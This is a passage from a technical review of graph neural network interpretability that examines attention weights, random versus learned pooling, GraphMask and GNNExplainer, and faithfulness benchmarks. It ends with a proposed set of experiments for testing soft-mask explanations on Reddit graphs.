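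Knyazev and colleagues then used these scores as training targets for a new network with attention. This "weak supervision" doesn't require knowing the correct weights. On colour counting, ChebyNet trained this way scored 90% on larger graphs with an AUC of 99.9, and on the digits its AUC was 96.5. Counting triangles remained difficult, with 30% accuracy on larger graphs and an AUC of 88.

They also tested the method on three collections of real graphs, training on small graphs and testing mostly on larger ones. On COLLAB, which also appears in the soft-mask pictures, accuracy was 65.9% without attention, 65.7% with unsupervised attention and 67.0% with weak supervision. These differences are smaller than the spread between runs. In one split of D&D, a collection of proteins, unsupervised attention raised accuracy from 29.7% to 51.9%, and weak supervision raised it further to 54.3%.

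COLLAB also shows how hard it is to say what the correct weights would be on real data. Each graph contains a researcher and their collaborators, so Knyazev and colleagues expect the central nodes to be important. The central researcher is linked to everyone else in the graph. But in the soft-mask pictures, such well-connected nodes get lower weights, and Yang and colleagues consider that pattern sensible too.

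These experiments are from 2019 and used networks with only two or three layers. The 2026 digit experiments of Azzolin and colleagues showed that newer designs still have the problem.

### Replacing learned clusters with random ones

The claim about Reddit is about hierarchy, but none of the three tasks requires a network to combine parts into larger ones. Networks that merge nodes into clusters provide a more direct test. If a task requires a particular grouping and the network learns it during training, replacing that grouping with a random one should reduce accuracy.

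Mesquita, Souza and Kaski (2020), in *Rethinking pooling in graph neural networks*, made this replacement in three kinds of network:

- Graclus is a fixed clustering algorithm that groups closely linked nodes. They ran it on the *complement* of each graph, in which two nodes have a link exactly when they have none in the original, so that it grouped unlinked nodes instead.
- In DiffPool, they drew each node's shares in the clusters at random before training and never updated them.
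- A graph memory network (GMN) assigns nodes to clusters by their similarity to learned reference vectors. They again used fixed random shares.

They left the rest of each neural network unchanged and trained it 20 times per task. In the table, IMDB-B contains graphs of film actors, and the last column is the average error in predicting a property of molecules (lower is better).

| | NCI1 (%) | IMDB-B (%) | Digits (%) | ZINC (error) |
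|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graclus, linked nodes | 80.1 | 69.9 | 94.3 | 0.429 |
| Graclus, unlinked nodes | 80.2 | 70.9 | 94.5 | 0.431 |
| DiffPool, learned | 76.9 | 68.5 | 89.6 | 0.459 |
| DiffPool, random | 76.8 | 68.7 | 89.4 | 0.457 |
| GMN, learned | 80.2 | 69.9 | 92.4 | 0.409 |
| GMN, random | 80.2 | 66.8 | 94.0 | 0.400 |
| No clusters, average of all nodes | 79.7 | 71.1 | 95.2 | 0.443 |

Only the GMN on IMDB-B lost more than a fraction of a point, and results on that dataset vary by several points between runs. The last row is equally strong evidence against a hierarchical interpretation, because a network with no clusters did about as well as the others.

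Mesquita and colleagues found that the layers before the clustering step had already made the node states within a graph very similar. In the extreme case, every node has the same state h, and cluster j receives

$$\sum_i s_{ij}\,h = h \sum_i s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is node i's share in cluster j. The result then depends on the total share in the cluster but not on which nodes contributed it.

To test this explanation, they left only one layer before the clustering step, so the states had less chance to become similar. On the digits, Graclus then scored 89.1% when it grouped linked nodes and 81.0% when it grouped unlinked ones, so a sensible grouping now mattered. DiffPool's score fell, but it was still about the same with learned clusters (66.6%) as with random ones (66.4%).

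A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of *Rethinking pooling in graph neural networks* questioned whether the result would hold for graphs much larger than the 20 to 60 nodes typical of the main experiments. The published version includes D&D, whose graphs average 284 nodes, and DiffPool did no worse there with random clusters (78.3%) than with learned ones (76.9%). Another reviewer pointed out that a graph's complement contains all the information in the original, so clustering the complement is not the same as discarding the structure, but this objection doesn't affect the results with random clusters.

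### A task that needs the later layers

A stronger objection came from Bianchi and Lachi (2023), in *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks*. Random clusters do not discard much. As long as each node's shares sum to 1, the cluster vectors still add up to the sum of all node states:

$$\sum_j \sum_i s_{ij}\,h_i = \sum_i h_i \sum_j s_{ij} = \sum_i h_i$$

Bianchi and Lachi prove that, under suitable conditions, clusters of this kind preserve the network's ability to tell graphs apart. Random clusters do damage the smaller graph that they form, because its links no longer reflect the original structure, but this harms only the layers after the clustering step. If the earlier layers have already found what the task requires, such as a small group of atoms, the damage will not show in the model's accuracy.

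They therefore built a collection called EXPWL1, in which the layer after the clustering step is essential. Its 3,000 graphs average 76 nodes and represent logical formulas. The task is to predict whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. The graphs come in pairs with opposite labels. Most of the networks had two layers before the clustering step and one after it. In the rows below, the clustering step reduced each graph to about a tenth of its nodes.

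| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No clusters or deletion | 99.3 ± 0.3 |
| DiffPool, learned clusters | 97.0 ± 2.4 |
| MinCut, learned clusters | 98.8 ± 0.4 |
| Random clusters | 91.7 ± 1.3 |
| Graclus, linked nodes | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
| Graclus, unlinked nodes | 91.9 ± 1.2 |
| Top-k, learned scores | 67.9 ± 13.9 |
| Top-k, random scores | 62.8 ± 1.8 |

Learned clusters beat random ones by five to seven points, so the finding of Mesquita and colleagues does not hold for every task. But the reply only weakly supports the idea that training finds the hierarchy a task requires. Graclus, which groups linked nodes without any learning, did best in this table. The gain could therefore come from keeping neighbours together, whether or not the clusters match meaningful parts of a formula. Models with random clusters still classified more than 90% of the graphs correctly.

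The last two rows concern node weights rather than clusters. Learned top-k scores did only five points better than random ones, a difference well within the spread of the learned scores' own results. Perhaps no set of eight nodes out of 76 contains enough information to classify a formula, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that training chose the wrong nodes.

The soft-mask network resembles top-k pooling in that a mask near zero removes a node's state instead of moving it to a cluster. Random masks could therefore reduce accuracy more than random clusters do, so the DiffPool results don't show that the masks on Reddit are arbitrary. They do weaken the inference that a network with good accuracy has learned a hierarchy.

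### When the expected answer is wrong

AUC may also be low because the network solves the task in a way we didn't expect, even if the weights correctly show which nodes it uses. For example, a network could count green nodes by subtracting the other colors from the total. In a graph of ten nodes, with five red and two blue, it would compute 10 − 5 − 2 = 3 green nodes. Weights that accurately reflected this method would highlight the seven red and blue nodes, and their AUC would be 0.

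The subtraction rule would fail on new colours, because it would count them as green. The unsupervised top-k network did fail on them, but it also failed on larger graphs with the old colours, where subtraction should still work. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show which rule it used. The same problem arises with the digits, since the black patches around a digit also outline its shape.

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) identified several ways in which comparison with an expected answer can mislead, as Chaszczewicz (2023) describes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* They studied explanation methods rather than learned weights, but their argument applies to any such comparison.

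A network can treat one class as its default. Suppose every graph contains either motif A or motif B (a motif is a small, fixed pattern of nodes and edges). The network can learn to detect only B and predict A whenever it doesn't detect B. An explanation that omits motif A would then be correct, even though a benchmark would score it as wrong. *DT+GNN* (2022), which presents a graph neural network built from readable decision trees, reports a case like this. On graphs that contain either a house-shaped motif or a cycle, the network's explanations matched the expected answer for houses but not for cycles.

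A network may also need only part of the expected evidence. In the Tree-Cycle benchmark, the task is to recognise nodes in cycles attached to a balanced binary tree. The network in *DT+GNN* first finds the nodes with exactly two neighbours and then the nodes next to them. This is enough to separate the cycles from the tree, where most nodes have one or three neighbours. A complete explanation of the network's answer therefore doesn't have to include the whole cycle.

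Alternatively, the network may be bad at the task. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) warns that a weak network may rely on an entirely different rationale from the expected one. This applies to the triangle results, where the unsupervised networks were wrong on about a third or more of the ordinary graphs. Their low AUC might accurately reflect a poor method of counting.

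Agreement with the expected answer can also be misleading when that answer always lies close to the target, as it does in BA-Shapes. According to Chaszczewicz, Amara and colleagues later found that simple baselines such as PageRank, which ranks nodes by their links, almost always beat more sophisticated explanation methods on the older synthetic benchmarks.

Faber and colleagues designed three new benchmarks to avoid these problems. No explanation method did well on all three. Shin and colleagues later tested edge attention on one of them, Infection.

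### Two networks, two right answers

In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three networks on four synthetic benchmarks. Two were GIN and a similar network called GC. The third was GESN, which trains only its final classifier and leaves its message-passing weights at their initial random values. All three classified every graph correctly, but they seem to have done so in different ways.

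Fontanesi and colleagues found that a graph's average degree is enough to determine its class in three of the benchmarks. In BA2Motif, each graph contains either a five-node house, which has six edges, or a five-node cycle, which has five. The extra edge raises the average degree from 2 to 2.08, so a network can classify the graphs without recognising either shape. For classification by average degree, Fontanesi and colleagues took the nodes with more than three neighbours as the correct explanation, because these nodes raise the average.

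They then compared both possible answers with the output of two explanation methods, Integrated Gradients and CAM, which adds up each node's contribution to the final score. The table gives the AUC on BA2Motif, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | House or cycle, Integrated Gradients | House or cycle, CAM | High-degree nodes, Integrated Gradients | High-degree nodes, CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 0.769 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
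| GIN | 1.0 | 0.911 | 0.412 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.843 | 0.958 | 0.965 |

GESN's explanations match the high-degree nodes perfectly but are a mediocre match for the house or cycle alone. GIN's explanations show the opposite pattern, which suggests that GIN did recognise the shapes.

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GC also used the shapes, but on this benchmark both methods produced explanations for GC that fit the high-degree nodes better. The evidence for GIN is also less clear on the other two benchmarks that average degree can solve, where Integrated Gradients gave GIN a perfect score for the high-degree nodes. They attribute this score to the method, because the nodes in these graphs have no informative features, and gradients then tend to be largest at nodes with many neighbours. They also chose the second answer after inspecting the explanations, so a new benchmark would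 be a stronger test. But the existence of two rules does not depend on any explanation method, because the average degrees of the two classes never overlap.

A network can also rely on one part of a graph while its explanation highlights another part that the task was expected to require. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) describes the MixMotif dataset, in which a motif determines the class but the rest of the graph can be made to correlate with the class. A network trained on the correlated version can rely on the rest of the graph instead of the motif. PGExplainer still highlighted mostly the motif, much as it did for a network trained without the correlation.

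A network can also classify REDDIT-BINARY graphs using the degree statistics of Cai and Wang. A network that mainly uses degrees could therefore have weights that follow the expected order from leaves to root, and weights that depart from this order could still accurately reflect what their network uses.

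## Experiments that can confirm or refute a reading

A picture of node weights records what a network computed for one graph. An intervention changes, for example, a node's features or its mask and measures how the output responds. Suppose the picture shows some nodes in a Reddit graph as pale, meaning they have low weights, which suggests that the network ignored them. If changing the features of all those nodes flips the predicted class, we have a reason to think the network did use them.

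### When the altered graph is unlike the training data

Most interventions on graphs delete nodes or edges, which makes the model's response hard to interpret. Suppose every training graph has a hub with 80 to 120 leaves, and the number of leaves has nothing to do with the label. The classifier has only received sums over that many leaves, so its output for other sums is arbitrary. If we delete 60 of a hub's 100 leaves and the prediction changes, the leaves will seem to matter, even though the prediction changed only because the graph was unlike any the network had processed.

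Deletion tests are also harder to interpret on the Reddit graphs, because each node's feature is its number of neighbours. If we delete one of a hub's 100 neighbours and leave the hub's feature at 100, the feature no longer matches the number of links, which never happens in training. If we update the feature to 99, we have changed two nodes instead of one.

A partial remedy is to delete a random part of the same size and compare the two effects, as Christiansen and colleagues did. If both deletions produce equally strange graphs, the difference between their effects should reflect how much the model uses the part in question. Another is to leave the graph intact and change only what an edge carries.

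### GraphMask: replacing messages instead of deleting them

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, took the second approach. They point out that a network trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when some nodes have few, so an edge may be needed only to keep the sums in their usual range. Their method, GraphMask, therefore looks for messages that it can replace with a constant. If $q_{uv}^{(k)}$ is the message from node u to node v in layer k, the new message is

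$$\tilde q_{uv}^{(k)} = z_{uv}^{(k)}\, q_{uv}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

GraphMask learns one replacement vector $b^{(k)}$ for each layer $k$. The gate $z_{uv}^{(k)}$ is 1 if the message stays and 0 if $b^{(k)}$ replaces it. Each edge has a separate gate in every layer, so the method can show that an edge matters in layer 1 but not in layer 3.

A small neural network g, the gate predictor, computes the gates:

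$$z_{uv}^{(k)} = g\big(h_u^{(k-1)},\ h_v^{(k-1)},\ q_{uv}^{(k)}\big)$$

The parameters of the original network stay fixed. GraphMask first runs that network normally to obtain the node states and messages, computes all the gates, and then runs the network again with the replacements. Training looks for the gate predictor and replacements that leave the fewest gates open while the output stays within a tolerance β of the original:

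$$\min_{g,\,b}\ \sum_{G}\sum_{k}\sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf{1}\big[z_{uv}^{(k)} \neq 0\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D\big[f(G),\, \tilde f(G)\big] \le \beta$$

Here f is the original network, $\tilde f$ is the network with replaced messages, and D measures the difference between their outputs. Schlichtkrull and colleagues set β to 0.03. The number of open gates has no useful gradient, so during training they draw each gate's value from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1 but can also give values in between. Training starts with every gate open and adds gates one layer at a time, from the top layer down.

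A closed gate means that the content of a message doesn't matter, but the edge may still matter. For example, suppose a network classifies graphs by the total at a hub, which adds up messages of 1 from each of its leaves. If the replacement message b is also 1, GraphMask can close every gate without changing the total. The result would suggest that the network needs no messages, even though all it does is count neighbours. This is a real risk on Reddit, where the network may use the number of neighbours. For the soft-mask network, we should also try zero as the replacement, which is less unusual there than in most networks because masks near zero are common in training.

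### Why all graphs share one gate predictor

We could also choose the gates for each graph separately, as GNNExplainer does with its masks. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that this leads to *hindsight bias*, in which the search finds a small set of edges that would have produced the same prediction, even if the network did not rely on them.

They demonstrated this on star graphs with 6 to 12 leaves and coloured edges. A one-layer network was given two colours and had to decide whether the first was more common than the second, which it did correctly for every graph. Suppose a star has five black edges, three blue edges and two of other colours, and the network is asked whether black outnumbers blue. The network must count all eight black and blue edges. A search on this one graph can keep a single black edge and still get the same answer, because one is more than none. If black does not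 outnumber blue, the search can drop every edge.

The table compares the edges each method kept with the correct edges. Precision is the percentage of kept edges that are correct, and recall is the percentage of correct edges that the method kept. The information bottleneck adds noise to the messages to identify which ones matter.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the largest removable set, per graph | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
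| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, gates fitted per graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, shared gate predictor | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The per-graph methods found edges that really matter but missed most of the others. The shared predictor found them all.

The task favours the shared predictor. All black edges in a star give it identical inputs, so it has to give them the same gate and cannot pick out one of the five. It also cannot tell which colour is more common, because it sets the gates before the network's only layer adds up the messages. In a deeper network, the node states in later layers may already contain the answer, and a shared predictor could then use it to choose edges, so sharing makes hindsight bias harder but doesn't rule it out.

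### GraphMask on two language models

The first model answers questions by combining facts from several documents. Its nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities. Three types of edge connect mentions that match, occur in the same document or refer to the same thing, and a fourth connects all remaining pairs. GraphMask kept 27% of the messages, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%. Dropping a random quarter of the kept messages lowered accuracy to 55.2%, so most of the messages GraphMask kept were not redundant.

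The fourth type makes up 73.5% of the edges. GraphMask kept some of the messages along these edges in the bottom layer but none in the two layers above. This resembles the claim about Reddit, that a network uses one part of the graph in early layers and another part in later layers, but here the evidence comes from an experiment.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also compared how different methods divide importance among the three layers:

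| | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMask, share of kept messages (%) | 51.6 | 28.8 | 19.6 |
| Integrated Gradients, share of total score (%) | 11.3 | 33.0 | 55.7 |
| GNNExplainer, share of total score (%) | 4.3 | 11.9 | 83.8 |
| Accuracy without any edges in that layer (%) | 33.1 | 41.6 | 52.0 |

Removing the bottom layer's edges harms the model most, yet GNNExplainer assigns that layer the least importance. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that GNNExplainer often keeps only a few top-layer edges that point to the predicted answer, because these are enough to reproduce the prediction. When they fitted GraphMask to each example separately, the result was similarly misleading, with 91.0% of the kept messages in the top layer.

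The unfamiliar-input problem may also affect the last row of the table. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues kept none of the messages that GraphMask had selected, in any layer, accuracy was 45.2%. Removing the bottom layer's edges let more information through, yet accuracy was only 33.1%. The likely explanation is that the first run used the learned replacements and the second simply removed the edges. If so, at least 12 of the 26 points lost in the second run came from the absence of messages rather than from what they contained.

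The second model identifies which words fill the roles around a verb or noun, such as who did something and to whom. It reads the sentence with a recurrent network, then applies one graph layer. GraphMask kept only 4% of the messages, and the F1 score fell from 87.1 to 86.6. In a version without the recurrent network, GraphMask kept 16% and the score fell from 83.8 to 83.1.

This model also multiplies each message by a learned number between 0 and 1, much as the soft-mask network does with node states. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested whether these built-in gates show which messages matter. The gates averaged 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Dropping every message with a gate more than one standard deviation below the average removed 42% of the edges and lowered F1 by 16.1%, whereas GraphMask had removed far more edges with almost no loss. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that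 the gates scale messages rather than select them. The comparison with GraphMask is uneven if the low-gate messages were dropped without being replaced. Even so, this is the closest published parallel to reading soft masks as importance, and low gate values did not reliably identify unimportant messages.

### How reliable are fitted masks?

GraphMask gave fairly consistent results when Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained it from five random starting points. The gates' agreement across runs was 0.65 for the question-answering model, and 0.79 and 0.74 for the two versions of the other model, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

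*Measuring What Matters* reports much worse results. It compares eight explanation methods on ten node and edge prediction tasks, using about two million explanations. Its main measure, *pertinence*, compares deleting edges in the order of their scores with deleting them in random orders. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explanation's order lowers the output more than a random order does, so a useless ranking should score about 0.5. Input × Gradient multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it.

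| Edge pertinence | Classifying nodes | Predicting a number for nodes | Classifying edges | Predicting a number for edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The paper advises against using GraphMask at all. But a score below 0.5 does not mean a ranking is worse than random, because the measure counts ties as failures. The measure also deletes edges without replacing their messages, whereas a GraphMask result implies only that the messages can be replaced without changing the prediction.

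The version of GraphMask may also matter. The benchmark builds on PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph neural networks, but the paper does not specify its GraphMask code. The library's own version, in *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer*, differs from the published method in three ways. It fits new gates for every prediction it explains, which brings back the risk of hindsight bias. It averages the gates over layers, so the result no longer shows in which layer an edge matters. It also normalises each message and sets negative entries to zero before applying the gate, so the network it examines differs from the original even with all gates open. In a two-layer network like those in the benchmark, the averaged gates can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a test would delete the edges in a largely arbitrary order. If the benchmark used this code, GraphMask's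 low scores are weak evidence about the method in the original paper.

*Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) derives a mathematical upper limit on how unfaithful an edge explanation like GraphMask's can be. The limit grows with how much the neighbours' states change when the discarded edges are left out, so it is a useful guarantee only if that change is small.

*Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) studies GNNExplainer and is closer to the Reddit case because it concerns whole graphs. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained networks to distinguish Erdős–Rényi random graphs, where links join random pairs of nodes, from Barabási–Albert random graphs, where new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, which produces hubs. Each node had four features: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours,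 its clustering coefficient (how many of its neighbours are linked to each other) and its core number (the largest k for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least k neighbours).

All the networks classified every graph correctly, but GNNExplainer's importance scores for the features changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the node states and even the random seed. Degree often scored no higher than core number or the neighbours' average degree, although the two kinds of graph differ mainly in degree.

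The last result is less damaging than it seems. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph brings three links, nearly every node has a core number of 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with 300 nodes and an average degree of 6, about 19 nodes have fewer than three neighbours and therefore a lower core number. A network could use this difference to separate the classes, and an explanation that highlighted core number would then be right.

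The changes between seeds are more worrying. A new seed may produce a network that uses other features, or GNNExplainer may produce different scores each time it is run on the same network. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that they can't separate the two. *Measuring What Matters* ran GNNExplainer repeatedly on the same networks, and the feature scores hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.96 or 0.97 out of 1. The tasks were different, but this suggests that much of the variation between seeds comes from the networks. An explanation may therefore be accurate for one trained network but not apply to a network trained with another seed.

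### Choosing what to change and how to measure it

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) show in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that the same explanation of the same network can be highly faithful when a test permits one set of changes to the graph and unfaithful when it permits another. They scored the sufficiency of explanations from three self-explaining networks on a synthetic dataset. CIGA scored 65 when the test could replace the rest of the graph with part of another graph, and 73 when it could only remove edges. The other two networks swapped order between the two tests, although the differences between them were within the spread of the results.

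Azzolin and colleagues also found that common measures of necessity do not penalise useless edges. Suppose only one edge in an explanation matters. A test that deletes each edge with a probability of one half removes the important edge half the time, whether the explanation has two edges or ten. A test that deletes exactly one edge removes the important one in half of the trials with two edges, but in only a tenth of the trials with ten. When they expanded the explanation from the self-explaining network GSAT from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the older measure rose from 18 to 21, while a measure with a fixed number of deletions fell from 54 to 34. Tests that compare groups of nodes should therefore change the same number of nodes in each group.

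We should also test whether changing low-weight nodes affects the output much less than an equal change to high-weight ones. We shouldn't require low-weight nodes to have no effect at all. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a network can distinguish all neighbourhoods, a perfectly faithful explanation is uninformative, because almost everything within the network's reach affects the output a little.

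Forcing low scores to be exactly zero doesn't reliably avoid the issue. When Azzolin and colleagues did this to GSAT, its accuracy on one synthetic dataset fell from 92% to 53% and its faithfulness from 61 to 24. When they did it to another network, RAGE, faithfulness on a different dataset rose from 33 to 46 with no loss of accuracy.

### A proposal for testing the Reddit pictures

The following six tests are a proposal. They compare three explanations of why the middle of a Reddit graph is pale in layer 1 and darker later:

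- **Hierarchy:** the network encodes the outer parts first and then combines them at the nodes that connect them.
- **Degree control:** the masks respond to the number of neighbours, for instance to keep the states of hubs from growing too large.
- **Leakage:** the mask generator passes information about pale nodes, or about the label itself, through the masks of other nodes.

More than one of them can be true. The table gives the result that would favour each.

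| Test | Hierarchy | Degree control | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relate weights to degree and position | Position predicts weight among nodes of equal degree | Degree predicts weight and position adds nothing | Weights differ by class at equal degree and position |
| 2. Compare with an untrained generator | The order from leaves to root appears only after training | Weights already follow degree before training | No clear prediction |
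| 3. Replace masks with a function of degree | Predictions change | Predictions stay the same | Predictions change |
| 4. Shuffle masks among nodes of equal degree | Predictions change even within one graph | Predictions stay the same | Predictions follow the label of the graph that supplied the masks |
| 5. Swap masks between layers | Networks trained with the reverse order do worse | Networks trained with the reverse order do equally well | No clear prediction |
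| 6. Change the pale nodes | Little effect, with old or new masks | No clear prediction | Large effect only with new masks |

REDDIT-12K is a good place to start, because the soft-mask network did better there than simple degree statistics. We would train about ten networks with the same settings and different random seeds, and test each one only on graphs it had not trained on. The number of networks matters more than the number of nodes, since all the nodes in one network, even thousands of them, get their masks from the same generator. If the direction of an effect were random in each network, it would be the same in all ten with a probability of about 0.002.

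**1. Degree and position.** To test whether the masks reflect hierarchy or degree, we need a definition of position that depends on neither the drawing nor the degree. One option is to repeatedly remove all nodes with at most one neighbour and record the round in which each node disappears. Nodes that never disappear form the innermost group. Take two hubs with 50 leaves each, joined only through a user m. The leaves go in round 1, the hubs in round 2 and m in round 3, so m is the most central node even though it has only two neighbours. In layer 1, m should be pale like the hubs if the masks reflect hierarchy, and nearly as dark as the leaves if they reflect degree.

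For every layer, we would rank the nodes of each graph by weight and test whether the peeling round predicts the rank among nodes of equal degree. We would use ranks rather than the weights themselves because the scale of a layer's masks is arbitrary. In layer 1, a node's position can affect its weight only through its neighbours' degrees, because the generator has no other information about the node's surroundings at that layer.

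An untrained generator may make hubs very pale in some networks and very dark in others, so we would record each network's masks before and after training. If hubs start out pale in half of the networks and end up pale in all of them, training produced the pattern. If pale hubs stay pale and dark hubs stay dark, as often happened in the colour-counting task of Knyazev and colleagues, the published picture may reflect a lucky random initialization. We could also keep the generator's random parameters fixed and train only the rest of the network. If accuracy doesn't drop, the task doesn't require learned masks.

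**3. Masks from degree alone.** For each layer, we would average the masks of all training nodes with a given degree and use these averages in place of the generator's masks. If the predictions stay the same, the network needs only one mask per degree and layer. If they change, the original masks may contain something more, such as position or leaked information, or the new combinations of masks may be unfamiliar to the network. To check the second possibility, we should repeat the test with networks trained from the start on one learned mask per degree and layer. We also need a control network trained with every mask fixed at 1. If it does equally well, this collection can't show which masks the task requires.

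**4. Shuffling at equal degree.** This test moves the actual masks between nodes with the same number of neighbours, so it produces less unusual inputs than the averages do. But a hub with 101 neighbours may be the only node of that degree in its graph, in which case its mask never moves and goes untested. For such a node, we can take the mask from a node of the same degree in another graph.

We could also test for leakage by replacing a graph's masks with those from a graph with the same label, then with those from a graph with a different label, and comparing the results. In the earlier two-node example, node a has a mask of 0.88 when the hidden signal is 1 and 0.12 when it is 0. If the signal is 1 but we give node a the mask of 0.12 from another graph, the prediction changes to 0. In the Reddit networks, such a result would show that the masks carry information about the label. It would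 not rule out hierarchy, because threads in different classes may have different shapes.

**5. Swapping layers.** In the earlier five-node path a–b–c–d–e, with features 1 to 5, node c is the root node and the other four are leaf nodes, because each has links only inside its own part. The masks kept only a, b, d and e in layer 1 and only c in layer 3, and the readout was 12. If we swap these two sets of masks, layer 1 keeps only c's feature of 3. Layer 2 passes it to b and d, and layer 3 gives a, b, d and e a state of 3 each. The readout is again 12, but it is now four times c's feature instead of the sum of the other four nodes' features (1 + 2 + 4 + 5). An unchanged output on one graph is therefore not enough, and we have to test many graphs.

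The masks of two layers in a trained network may also differ in scale, so to change only their order, we would keep each layer's mask values and assign them to nodes according to the other layer's ranking. This would probably still reduce accuracy, whether or not the network relies on the order, because each layer's matrix has adapted to its own masks. A fairer test is to train new networks with fixed masks, half of the networks with masks ordered from leaves to root and half with the reverse order. If both groups classify equally well, the task does not require the order in the pictures.

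**6. Changing the pale nodes.** We would give the palest nodes in layer 1 the degree features of other nodes and run the network twice, once with the old masks and once with masks recomputed by the generator. An effect with the old masks must come through the states and messages of the changed nodes. Any additional effect with the new masks comes through the generator. As a control, we would make the same change to the same number of dark nodes with similar degrees. The Extension Sufficiency Test of Azzolin and colleagues also recomputes the scores, but it removes nodes and edges, which this test leaves in place.

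Changing a hub's feature does not change its number of neighbours, which the network can recover in layer 2 by adding up messages. A second version of the test therefore changes the number of neighbours. If two pale hubs have 100 leaves each, we can move 20 leaves from one to the other, leaving the hubs with 80 and 120. The graph keeps the same number of nodes and links, and every leaf still has one neighbour. If the output changes considerably with the old masks, the network uses the sizes of hubs that look unused in the first picture.
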